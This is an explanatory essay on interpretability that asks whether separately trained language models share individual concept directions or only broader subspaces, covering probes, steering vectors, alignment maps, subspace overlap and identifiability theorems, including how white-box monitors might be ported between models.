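# Do language models share individual directions or only broader subspaces?

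## What would it mean for two models to share a direction or a subspace?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

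Hidden states carry information that may never appear in the output, such as whether the model is about to answer a question wrongly. Interpretability researchers study them for that reason, and some developers run small classifiers on them to catch misuse. Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that such a classifier works in the coordinates of one model. A developer who replaces the model may have to collect labelled examples and pick a layer again, then fit and validate a new classifier.

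Yet separately trained models often seem to represent the same things. How much of the work on one model could carry over to another depends on how specific the similarity is. Two models might share the individual directions that represent single concepts, or broader subspaces within which each model has its own axes, or they might merely represent the same inputs as similar to each other.

### Directions, and the tools built on them

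A hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in that space. The dot product $v^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ moves $h$ along $v$. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of several directions. Two directions span a plane unless they are identical or opposite.

Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. The best-known statement of this hypothesis is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. It proposed that features are the basic unit of a neural network and that each feature is a direction.

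Researchers have several ways to find a direction. The simplest is to take a mean difference, for example by subtracting the average hidden state of English sentences from the average hidden state of French ones. Another is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on labelled hidden states. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$, where $w$ is the direction, and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states while the model runs to change its output.

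A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each hidden state from a few active entries. An SAE feature is one of these entries, including its direction and the record of when it is active. All of these tools represent what they learn as vectors in one model's space.

### Why the raw numbers do not line up

A direction in Llama-3.1-8B cannot be compared directly with one in Qwen2.5-3B, because a vector of 4,096 numbers has no dot product with a vector of 2,048. Equal width helps little. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both use 4,096 numbers, but the seventeenth coordinate in one does not correspond to the seventeenth in the other.

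This is because layers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices. Suppose an engineer applies the same rotation $Q$ to every matrix that writes to the stream and the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it. Every hidden state is then rotated by $Q$, but the rotations cancel and the model's outputs stay the same. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for models with RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, and first converts models with the older LayerNorm into that form. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) concludes that such a change can generally go undetected.

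Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters. A random rotation made the predictions very slightly worse on average, but the change was much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

The same work found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, whereas large values should spread over many coordinates if the axes were wholly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model, where the effect disappears when plain gradient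 descent replaces Adam. So trained models do have some special axes as a by-product of training, but this gives no reason to expect those axes to match between two models.

The problem is easy to see in word vectors, an older technology that gives each word a single fixed vector. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors of about 20,000 English words in two collections, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's two vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) was 0.01, so the collections look almost unrelated when compared by raw coordinates.

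### How the question arose: counting matching neurons

Researchers first looked for agreement between individual neurons, where the choice of axes matters. The feed-forward part of a layer takes the hidden state, computes a few thousand intermediate numbers, called neurons, and passes each one separately through a nonlinear function. A rotation would mix the neurons before the nonlinear function and change the result, so in general two networks that compute in the same way can differ only in the order (and sometimes the scale) of their neurons.

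Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and correlated their neurons over the ImageNet validation images. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. They also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons. The predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but have different basis vectors for them.

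Subspace-level claims about language models trace back to that conclusion, but the evidence for it was limited. From the third layer on, the weighted sums predicted poorly even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the claim that analogous features form across models and tasks. If it were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look features up in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture turned up in several image networks. They also warned that correlation can mislead, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector are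 active on many of the same pictures.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted how many neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and found each neuron's best-correlated partner in every other model. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, to show how much of the match depends on the neurons themselves. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in a GPT-2 medium model exceeded 0.5 on this measure. In GPT-2 small, the share was 4.16%. The conditions favoured finding matches, since the models compared had the same architecture and data.

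Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training and found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%. The share depends heavily on the threshold used. At the last checkpoint, it is 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had minimal effect. Taken at face value, this result means the model needs only about 6% of its feed-forward neurons, which is surprising enough that the experiment needs repeating in larger models.

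Either way, a catalogue of one model's neurons would describe only a few percent of the neurons in its sibling model. The residual stream has no neurons, so any agreement between hidden states must be in directions or in something coarser, such as subspaces.

### Four claims of decreasing strength

| Claim | What may differ between the models | What could move to a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | The order of the neurons (a permutation) | Labels for individual neurons |
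| Same directions | One change of coordinates for the whole space | Single probes, steering vectors and SAE features |
| Same subspaces | One change of coordinates, plus a separate choice of axes inside each subspace | The location of a family of concepts, but no single vector |
| Same pattern of resemblance | Anything that roughly keeps similar inputs similar | Which inputs belong together |

The second claim, direction-level universality, is that one change of coordinates, fitted without reference to a given concept, maps that concept's direction in one model onto its direction in the other. The third claim, subspace-level universality, is that the change of coordinates matches the subspaces that hold related concepts, but not the individual directions inside them.

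Both claims become weaker as the allowed change of coordinates becomes more flexible. A rotation, with or without a reflection, preserves lengths and angles. If the directions for "French" and "formal" are 70 degrees apart in one model, a rotation can match them to the other model's directions only if those are also 70 degrees apart. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear, so it can turn 70 degrees into 90. It still maps planes to planes, and if one vector is a linear combination of others, its image is the same combination of their images. An affine map adds a constant shift to a linear map.

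The shift $c$ is mostly harmless. If $h \mapsto Ah + c$ maps one model's activations to the other's, the mean difference between French and English sentences becomes $A(\bar h_F - \bar h_E)$, because $c$ cancels. For a probe, the shift adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the AUROC but makes the original threshold wrong. A monitor can therefore have a perfect AUROC on a new model and still flag every input.

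Stretching causes more trouble, because it changes probes and steering vectors by different rules. If the hidden states change by $h \mapsto Mh$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$, but a probe $w$ must become $M^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores as before. The two rules coincide only if $M$ is a rotation, so with any other linear map, applying the steering-vector rule to a probe gives the wrong probe. Within one model, normalisation provably reduces the maps that leave behaviour unchanged from all invertible maps to rotations and an overall scale.

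Resemblance, the weakest claim, would be strong evidence if it were exact. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the standard fact that the inner products among a set of vectors determine the set up to a rotation. If two models agreed exactly on all inner products among enough hidden states, a rotation would map every hidden state in one model to its counterpart in the other, and every mean difference too. In practice, resemblance is weak evidence because the agreement is partial and the scores average over many pairs of inputs. Two models can score fairly well because their large clusters are arranged similarly, even if the finer distinctions within those clusters are arranged differently.

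### Fitting the change of coordinates

To fit a map, researchers run the same anchor texts through both models and collect matched hidden states $x_i$ from model A and $y_i$ from model B. They subtract each model's average and stack the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation $R$ that makes $\sum_i \|Rx_i - y_i\|^2$ as small as possible. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so this amounts to making the sum of the dot products $y_i^\top R x_i$ as large as possible, and the singular value decomposition gives the answer directly:

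$$R = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = Y^\top X .$$

The formula also works when the two models have different widths. The map then acts as a rotation on a matched subspace and sends the rest to zero. After centring, $n$ anchor texts can match at most $n-1$ dimensions, so 300 texts match at most 299 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the map discards any part of a concept that lies outside the matched subspace.

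Ridge regression is the usual way to fit an unrestricted linear map:

$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2 \;=\; Y^\top\left(XX^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}X .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small. When $\lambda$ is small, the map may strongly amplify directions along which model A's hidden states hardly vary, and so fit noise. Murphy and Brostow point out that $W$ approaches $Y^\top X/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows. The Procrustes formula computes its rotation from the same matrix, $Y^\top X$, so the two methods are the ends of a scale. If ridge does much better than the rotation on new data, the models differ by some stretching or shearing.

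Moschella and colleagues avoid fitting altogether. They describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$r(x) = \big(s(h(x), h(a_1)), \dots, s(h(x), h(a_k))\big),$$

where $s$ is the cosine. Every model gets $k$ coordinates, whatever its width, and the coordinates do not change if someone rotates, reflects or rescales the whole space. Shifts do change them, and so does shear. With 300 anchor words, the average cosine between the FastText and Word2Vec versions of a word rose from 0.01 to 0.86. That number alone might flatter the method, because lists of similarities to the same 300 words could resemble each other for most words. The ranking is more telling: a word's nearest neighbour in the other collection was usually the word itself (mean reciprocal rank 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect).

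Bakker and Louizos apply the idea to language models, using angles instead of cosines. In their main version, they also join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so they don't have to match layers between the two models.

A probe on anchor coordinates may look as if it needed only the weakest of the four claims, but it needs more. Take a linear probe with weights $w_j$ on the cosines. Its score is $\sum_j w_j \cos(h, a_j)$, which equals the dot product of the normalised hidden state with $\sum_j w_j \hat a_j$, where $\hat a_j$ is the unit vector of anchor $j$. The probe therefore reads a direction, built from the anchors by a recipe. In model B the same recipe builds a direction from B's own anchor vectors, and the probe works only if that one also tracks the concept. (With angles in place of cosines this holds approximately.)

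### What a fair test requires

Any nonzero vector can be mapped to any other by some linear map. Given a "French" direction $u$ in model A and an arbitrary nonzero vector $v$ in model B, the matrix $vu^\top$ maps $u$ onto the direction of $v$. A rotation can do the same for any two unit vectors. Finding a map that aligns one concept's directions in two models is therefore no evidence that the models share that direction. Adding more data doesn't necessarily help, because an unrestricted linear map can usually fit all the anchor texts perfectly when there are fewer texts than dimensions, even if the pairs are shuffled.

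The remedy is to fit the map on data unrelated to the concept and test it on the concept. Murphy and Brostow's test between language models is a good example. For each word, they compute the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They fit a rotation on 6,000 words and test it on 300 others that share no word stem with the first group, so a rotation fitted on "dogs" is never tested on "dog". They compare the result with the receiving model's own vector for the word, a random direction, and a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. The shuffled rotation shows why held-out words matter. It reaches a similarity of 0.40 on the words used for fitting, compared with 0.77 for the true pairing, but on held-out words its steering effects do not correlate positively with those of the receiver's own vectors.

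It is debatable how unrelated the fitting data must be, because any large sample of ordinary text contains some French and some formal prose. A lenient test only keeps the concept's labels out of the fitting. A stricter test also removes examples of the concept and closely related ones, so passing it is stronger evidence.

Once the map has carried a direction across, three scores are useful.

- **Cosine with the target's own direction.** Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0 give or take 0.016, so even 0.2 is far from chance. It is also far from a match. The realistic ceiling lies below 1, since two estimates of one concept's direction inside a single model rarely coincide.
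- **Share inside the target's concept subspace.** If $P$ projects onto the subspace that holds the related concepts in model B, this is $\|PRu\|^2 / \|Ru\|^2$, the fraction of the mapped vector's squared length that lies there. A high share with a middling cosine is the signature of subspace-level agreement.
- **Effect on behaviour.** Does the mapped vector steer model B, or the mapped probe classify its hidden states, and how much of the effect of B's own vector or probe does it achieve?

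The third score matters most to anyone who wants to reuse a tool, but it needs comparisons with neighbouring concepts, because a score for the intended concept alone doesn't show how coarse the match is. When Murphy and Brostow moved directions between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text, the intended class rose well above the shuffled control. Closely related classes rose two thirds as much, and the intended class beat all of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

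### When subspaces coincide and directions do not

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces coincide. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of these angles. A common summary for two $r$-dimensional subspaces is the average squared cosine, $\frac{1}{r}\|A^\top B\|_F^2$, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

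The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the level expected by chance. Let $P_A = AA^\top$ and $P_B = BB^\top$ be the projections onto the two subspaces, so that the overlap equals $\frac{1}{r}\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)$. If the second subspace is random, no direction is favored, so the average of $P_B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. This average has trace $r$, so the multiple is $r/d$. The expected overlap is then $\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{r}{d}\cdot\operatorname{tr}(P_A) = r/d$.

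The overlap expected by chance between two $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is $r/d$. For 10 dimensions in 4,096 this is 0.0024, so a measured overlap of 0.3 would be striking. For subspaces that fill 60% of the space, it is 0.6. Any two subspaces of that size share at least a fifth of the whole space's dimensions, whatever the models have learned. A reported overlap of 0.65 therefore can't be interpreted without the values of $r$ and $d$.

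The overlap also does not depend on the choice of axes within each subspace, since rotating the columns of $A$ among themselves leaves $\|A^\top B\|_F$ unchanged. Nor does canonical correlation, which is computed by finding the weighted sums of coordinates in each model that correlate best with those in the other. *Beyond Language* (2026) uses it to argue for universality. The paper extracts a "reasoning subspace" from each of several models, projects 324 inputs onto it, and finds canonical correlations above 0.79 between GPT-2 and Llama. The distances between the concepts' average positions also agree, with a correlation above 0.77. This is good evidence for a shared subspace, but it does not show whether a probe for any one concept would work when moved from one model to another.

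Two models can share a subspace but represent the same concepts along different directions within it. Suppose a map fitted on unrelated text has put models A and B into common coordinates, and both represent "French" and "formal" in the same plane. Model A represents French along $e_1$ and formal along $e_2$. Model B's directions are rotated by 45 degrees, with French along $f_1 = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and formal along $f_2 = (-e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$. Both principal angles are 0 and the subspace overlap is 1, but the cosine between the two French directions is 0.71, as is the cosine between the two formal directions.

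In terms of B's axes, A's French direction is $e_1 = (f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$, where $f_1$ is French and $f_2$ is formality. Its cosine with $f_1$ is 0.71, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it behaves differently from $f_1$. As a steering vector, it makes B's text more French and, by the same amount, less formal. As a probe, it gives a casual French message a high score but may miss a French contract, because the contract's formality cancels the contribution of French to the score.

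A further 45-degree turn within the plane would correct the map, but we can't tell that it's needed without labelled examples of French or formal text, and the original map was made without any. Even so, because the models share the plane, a new probe for model B needs only two weights instead of 4,096, so a handful of labelled examples may be enough to train it.

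## How much of a model's representation does its behaviour fix?

In the example of the shared plane, the French directions of models A and B stayed 45 degrees apart even after a map fitted on unrelated text had put the two models into common coordinates. Two models could not differ like this at the last layer if their outputs were identical and a few other conditions held. A single linear map would then take every final hidden state of A to its counterpart in B, so a map fitted on enough unrelated text would also fit the French. Theorems of this kind are about identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal representation. Real models never have identical outputs, so the theorems' usefulness for real models depends on how nearly their conclusions hold when the outputs are only close.

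### Identical scores at the last layer

A language model ends in a readout matrix $U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. For a text $x$, let $h(x)$ be the last hidden state after the final normalisation. The product $Uh(x)$ contains one score, or logit, per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the simplest version of the theorem. It has four assumptions:

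- Models A and B have the same width $d$ and the same vocabulary, and neither adds a bias to its scores.
- The scores agree on every text, so $U_B h_B(x) = U_A h_A(x)$.
- The final hidden states of A span the whole $d$-dimensional space.
- Both readout matrices have rank $d$, so every direction in either model affects some score.

There is then exactly one matrix $M$ with $h_B(x) = M h_A(x)$ for every text, and it is invertible.

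The proof is short. Because $U_B$ has rank $d$, it has a pseudoinverse $U_B^+$ with $U_B^+U_B = I$. Multiplying both sides of the score equation by $U_B^+$ gives

$$h_B(x) = U_B^+ U_A\, h_A(x), \qquad \text{so } M = U_B^+ U_A .$$

Substituting this into the score equation gives $U_B M h_A(x) = U_A h_A(x)$ for every text. Since the states $h_A(x)$ span the space, $U_B M = U_A$. If $M$ sent a nonzero vector to zero, $U_A$ would too, which is impossible because $U_A$ has full column rank. So $M$ is invertible. It is also unique, because two matrices that agree on a spanning set are equal.

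The formula for $M$ contains only the two readout matrices, so if two models met the assumptions, a developer could map every final-layer direction from one to the other without running any anchor texts. Direction-level universality would hold exactly at that layer, although $M$ may stretch and shear as well as rotate.

### From scores to probabilities

Probabilities contain slightly less information than scores, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, get around this by comparing ratios. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the readout vectors of tokens $a$ and $b$, the normalising sum of the softmax cancels:

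$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = (u_a - u_b)^\top h(x).$$

Two models with identical probabilities agree on all these differences, so the proof still works with $u_a - u_b$ in place of the readout vectors. It now needs $d+1$ tokens whose $d$ differences from the first token are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600, so it has far more than the $d+1$ required. They also note that random initial weights satisfy the condition with probability 1. A trained matrix can still come close to violating it, which matters once the outputs differ slightly.

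Because of softmax, all the readout vectors can also shift by the same vector $c$ without changing the output probabilities or the hidden states. If the readout has biases, all the hidden states can shift by a common vector too, because adjusting the biases cancels the effect. Lee and Kondor derive this case by appending a constant 1 to each hidden state and reusing the theorem, which gives an affine map, $h_B = M h_A + b$.

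### Unequal widths and directions without effect

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both the equal-width assumption and the diversity condition. Suppose the hidden states of a three-dimensional model all lie in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, while the differences between its readout vectors lie in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_3$. The dot product of a hidden state $(h_1, h_2, 0)$ with a readout difference $(g_1, 0, g_3)$ is $h_1g_1$, so $h_2$ has no effect on any probability. Another model could have the cube of $h_2$, or noise, in that coordinate and still produce the same outputs.

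In general, let $P_F$ project onto the span of the hidden states and $P_G$ onto the span of the readout differences. The rank of $P_FP_G$ is the number of dimensions that affect the output, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. In the example it is 1. They prove that two models have identical next-token probabilities exactly when their effective complexities are equal and invertible linear maps match the parts of their hidden states and readout vectors that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

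Suppose a model of width 4,096 and another of width 2,048 produced identical probabilities. The effective complexity could be at most 2,048, so at least half the dimensions of the wider model's final space would be free. This complicates monitoring, because one reason to probe hidden states is to find information that never appears in the output. If such information is in the free part of one model's space, the theorem doesn't imply that the other model has it.

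A model's behaviour fixes some linear properties of its representation. For example, suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some models, an affine function of the hidden state for the text alone gives the relevant part of the hidden state after the question. A linear probe on the hidden state for the text alone can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if asked. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this relation involves only directions that affect the output, it holds either in every model with the same next-token distribution or in none, so whether such a probe exists doesn't depend on one model's coordinates.

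A model's behaviour constrains less tightly which vectors are parallel. In many models, the difference between the readout vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". An equivalent model must keep these differences parallel only within the part of the space that affects the output.

### How steering vectors and probes move

Steering vectors and probes transform differently when hidden states change by $h \mapsto Mh$. The steered state $h+v$ becomes $Mh + Mv$, so a steering vector $v$ becomes $v' = Mv$. A probe's scores must stay the same, $w'^\top M h = w^\top h$ for every $h$, so $w$ becomes $w' = M^{-\top} w$.

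The dot product of a probe and a steering vector survives the change:

$$w'^\top v' = (M^{-\top}w)^\top (Mv) = w^\top M^{-1}Mv = w^\top v .$$

Adding a steering vector changes a probe's score by the same amount in every coordinate system. The lengths of steering vectors and probes, and the angles between two steering vectors or between two probes, depend on the coordinate system.

The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that the steering vectors for French and formality are perpendicular, that each concept's probe points in the same direction as its steering vector, and that $M$ doubles the first coordinate.

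| | Original coordinates | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| French steering vector | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Formality steering vector | $(1, -1)$ | $(2, -1)$ |
| Angle between the steering vectors | 90° | 53° |
| French probe | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 1)$ |
| Formality probe | $(1, -1)$ | $(0.5, -1)$ |
| Angle between the probes | 90° | 127° |
| French probe · French steering vector | 2 | 2 |
| French probe · formality steering vector | 0 | 0 |

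Readout vectors change by the same rule as probes, so every logit stays the same. But the two steering vectors are now closer together and the two probes further apart. Anyone who finds that two concepts are "orthogonal" in a model therefore needs a reason to trust that model's coordinates.

In the same example, a developer who moves the French probe by the steering rule gets $(2, 1)$ instead of the correct $(0.5, 1)$. The moved probe's dot product with the French steering vector is 5, but its dot product with the formality vector is now 3 instead of 0, so it partly detects formality.

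The same problem applies to Murphy and Brostow's work, because their word vectors transform like probes under a change of coordinates, but the experiments use them for steering.

Any probe $f$, linear or not, carries over to the new coordinates as $f' = f \circ M^{-1}$. Lee and Kondor identify which families of probes are preserved by every affine change of coordinates. Among finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous scalar probes, the only nonzero ones are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes (plus a constant) as degree 1. Probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates do not form such a family. In a test on synthetic 64-dimensional data with 20 random affine maps, full quadratic probes moved by the formula reproduced their scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A probe limited to a fixed set of 50 terms had an $R^2$ of −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

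### Normalisation fixes the angles inside one model

The stretch in the example works if the rest of the model is linear, but a transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm rescales every hidden state $h$ to the same length, $\sqrt d$, by computing $n(h) = \sqrt d\, h/\|h\|$. Its learned gains can be folded into the next weight matrix.

Without the factor $\sqrt d$, normalisation leaves the states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ unchanged and turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$. If we apply the same stretch as before and then normalise, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ still come out unchanged, but $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.89, 0.45)$. To undo the stretch, the next weight matrix would have to leave the first two vectors unchanged and map $(0.89, 0.45)$ back to $(0.71, 0.71)$. No matrix can do both, because only the identity leaves the first two unchanged, and it leaves the third unchanged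 too.

Murphy and Brostow prove the general result. For a matrix $T$ to absorb the change, we need $n(Mh) = T\,n(h)$ for every nonzero $h$. Rearranging gives

$$M^{-1}T\,h = \frac{\|h\|}{\|Mh\|}\,h .$$

So $M^{-1}T$ sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do this only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so $\|Mh\|/\|h\|$ is constant. A linear map that changes all lengths by the same factor is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) times a scale. LayerNorm leaves some extra freedom along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, but it first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes that direction before any layer receives the vector.

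The angles inside one model are therefore meaningful, and the cosines between its steering vectors don't come from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two models with RMSNorm would be a rotation apart at the last layer if their outputs were identical, but not necessarily otherwise. With the gains folded into the readouts, all final vectors in both models have length $\sqrt d$, so $M$ must preserve the length of each one. Given enough varied states, only a rotation does this.

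Separately trained models, however, compute different functions. Normalisation fixes the angle between the French and formality directions within each model, but an angle of 70 degrees in one need not be 70 degrees in another, so whether the angles agree has to be measured. Murphy and Brostow replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with Dynamic Tanh, a layer that does not normalise. Rotations still achieved as large a share of the best linear map's effect as before, so normalisation is probably not the main reason that rotations work as well as they do. They conjecture, but do not test, that the models have learned the same relations among concepts from the same world.

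### Ignoring what no probe responds to

Transferring a few linear probes requires much less than matching entire hidden states. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the probes. If $Wk_0 = 0$ for some direction $k_0$, adding $k_0$ to a hidden state doesn't change any probe's score. Lee and Kondor treat two hidden states as the same if they differ only by such a direction, and call the resulting space the probe-visible quotient. It has as many dimensions as $W$ has independent rows. With 11 independent probes on a model of width 4,096, it has 11 dimensions, and the other 4,085 don't affect the scores.

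They compute it by taking the singular value decomposition of $W$ and keeping the right singular vectors whose singular values are not close to zero. These vectors span the subspace that the probes respond to.

The corresponding theorem holds even if the models have different widths and the hidden states don't come from the final layer. Suppose the probes on A and the probes on B produce the same family of scoring functions over the same texts, and no nonzero combination of probes in either set is zero on every text. Then the two quotients are isomorphic, and each probe on A has exactly one counterpart among the probes on B. The proof maps each hidden state to its scores, which puts both models' states in a common space, and shows that this map loses only the invisible directions.

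The theorem assumes that B has linear probes with the same scores, though, so a developer can use it to work out what to align but not to show that the models agree. Lee and Kondor test this separately by moving safety monitors between models. The quotient is also less useful for steering, because it determines a steering vector only up to invisible directions, which can change the model's behaviour without changing the score of any probe in the set.

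With real probes the match is approximate. Lee and Kondor bound the error by the mismatch between the two models' scores divided by the smallest singular value of $W$ that they keep. Near-duplicate probes loosen this bound by making that singular value small. For two probes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98, it is $\sqrt{1-0.98} \approx 0.14$, so the bound allows an error about seven times the mismatch. Adding an "offensive" probe to an almost identical "toxic" probe therefore gives very little extra coverage and can make the whole set less stable.

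### When outputs are only close

In the ideal case Marconato and colleagues describe, two models have the same next-token distribution because both have enough capacity to represent the true distribution of the text and training finds the best solution. This can't quite happen, because a softmax gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. The theorems also assume that the models share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect a version restricted to shared tokens to hold for models with different vocabularies, but they have not proved it.

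If the scores are close, the hidden states are close to a linear match. In the proof above, $h_B - Mh_A = U_B^+(U_Bh_B - U_Ah_A)$ even when the scores differ. Lee and Kondor use this to show that if the squared difference between the two score vectors averages at most $\varepsilon^2$ over the texts, then

$$\text{average of } \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $U_B$. A readout that barely responds to some direction has a small $\sigma$, and the hidden states can then disagree a lot along that direction.

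This bound counts every token's score equally, including tokens that neither model is likely to produce. The usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, instead averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

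Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use this gap to construct a counterexample. In their first model, all readout vectors have length $\rho$, and each hidden state is closest in direction to the readout vector of the model's top predicted token. The second model has the same set of readout vectors but reassigns them among the tokens. Each hidden state moves with its top token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's readout vector. Both models make the same top prediction for every input, but the tokens have different neighbours, and for some reassignments no linear map takes the first model's hidden states to the second's.

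As $\rho$ grows, both models assign nearly all their probability to the same token and the KL divergence between them goes to zero, but their hidden states don't change. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the hidden states never rose above 0.001. Lee and Kondor's bound isn't useful here because the score differences grow in proportion to $\rho$.

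Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained image classifiers. They gave a network only two dimensions for its final representation and trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply equal representations. It is weaker evidence about models with close outputs, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, larger than in any of the simulated pairs. Two dimensions are also very few for separating ten classes.

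The counterexample should be less likely to arise in language models, because it requires the models to be almost certain about every input. Many texts have several plausible next words, so a good model can't be certain which one comes next. Whenever "dog" and "puppy" are both plausible, the ratio of their probabilities constrains the hidden state. But Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so any single text constrains the hidden state only loosely.

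They also construct a distance between output distributions that does limit how far apart the representations can be. It compares rescaled log-probabilities and takes the largest discrepancies without weighting tokens by their probability. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most $2d\varepsilon$. For a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound is too loose to be useful for current models. The trend in small synthetic classifiers is more encouraging. As Nielsen and colleagues widened the networks from 16 to 256 units, both the average distance and its spread across training runs fell, and the representations became more alike.

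A developer who wants to use output comparisons to justify moving a final-layer probe to another model should therefore compare log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Equal benchmark scores, or even a very low KL divergence, are not enough to justify the move.

### Earlier layers

Most probes and steering vectors work on middle layers, which these theorems don't cover. The proof assumes that both models apply a linear readout to the hidden state, but many nonlinear steps separate a middle layer from the output. One model might identify the language of a text by layer 10 and another by layer 20. Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem, and Lee and Kondor suggest that the relevant changes of coordinates in those layers may not be exactly affine.

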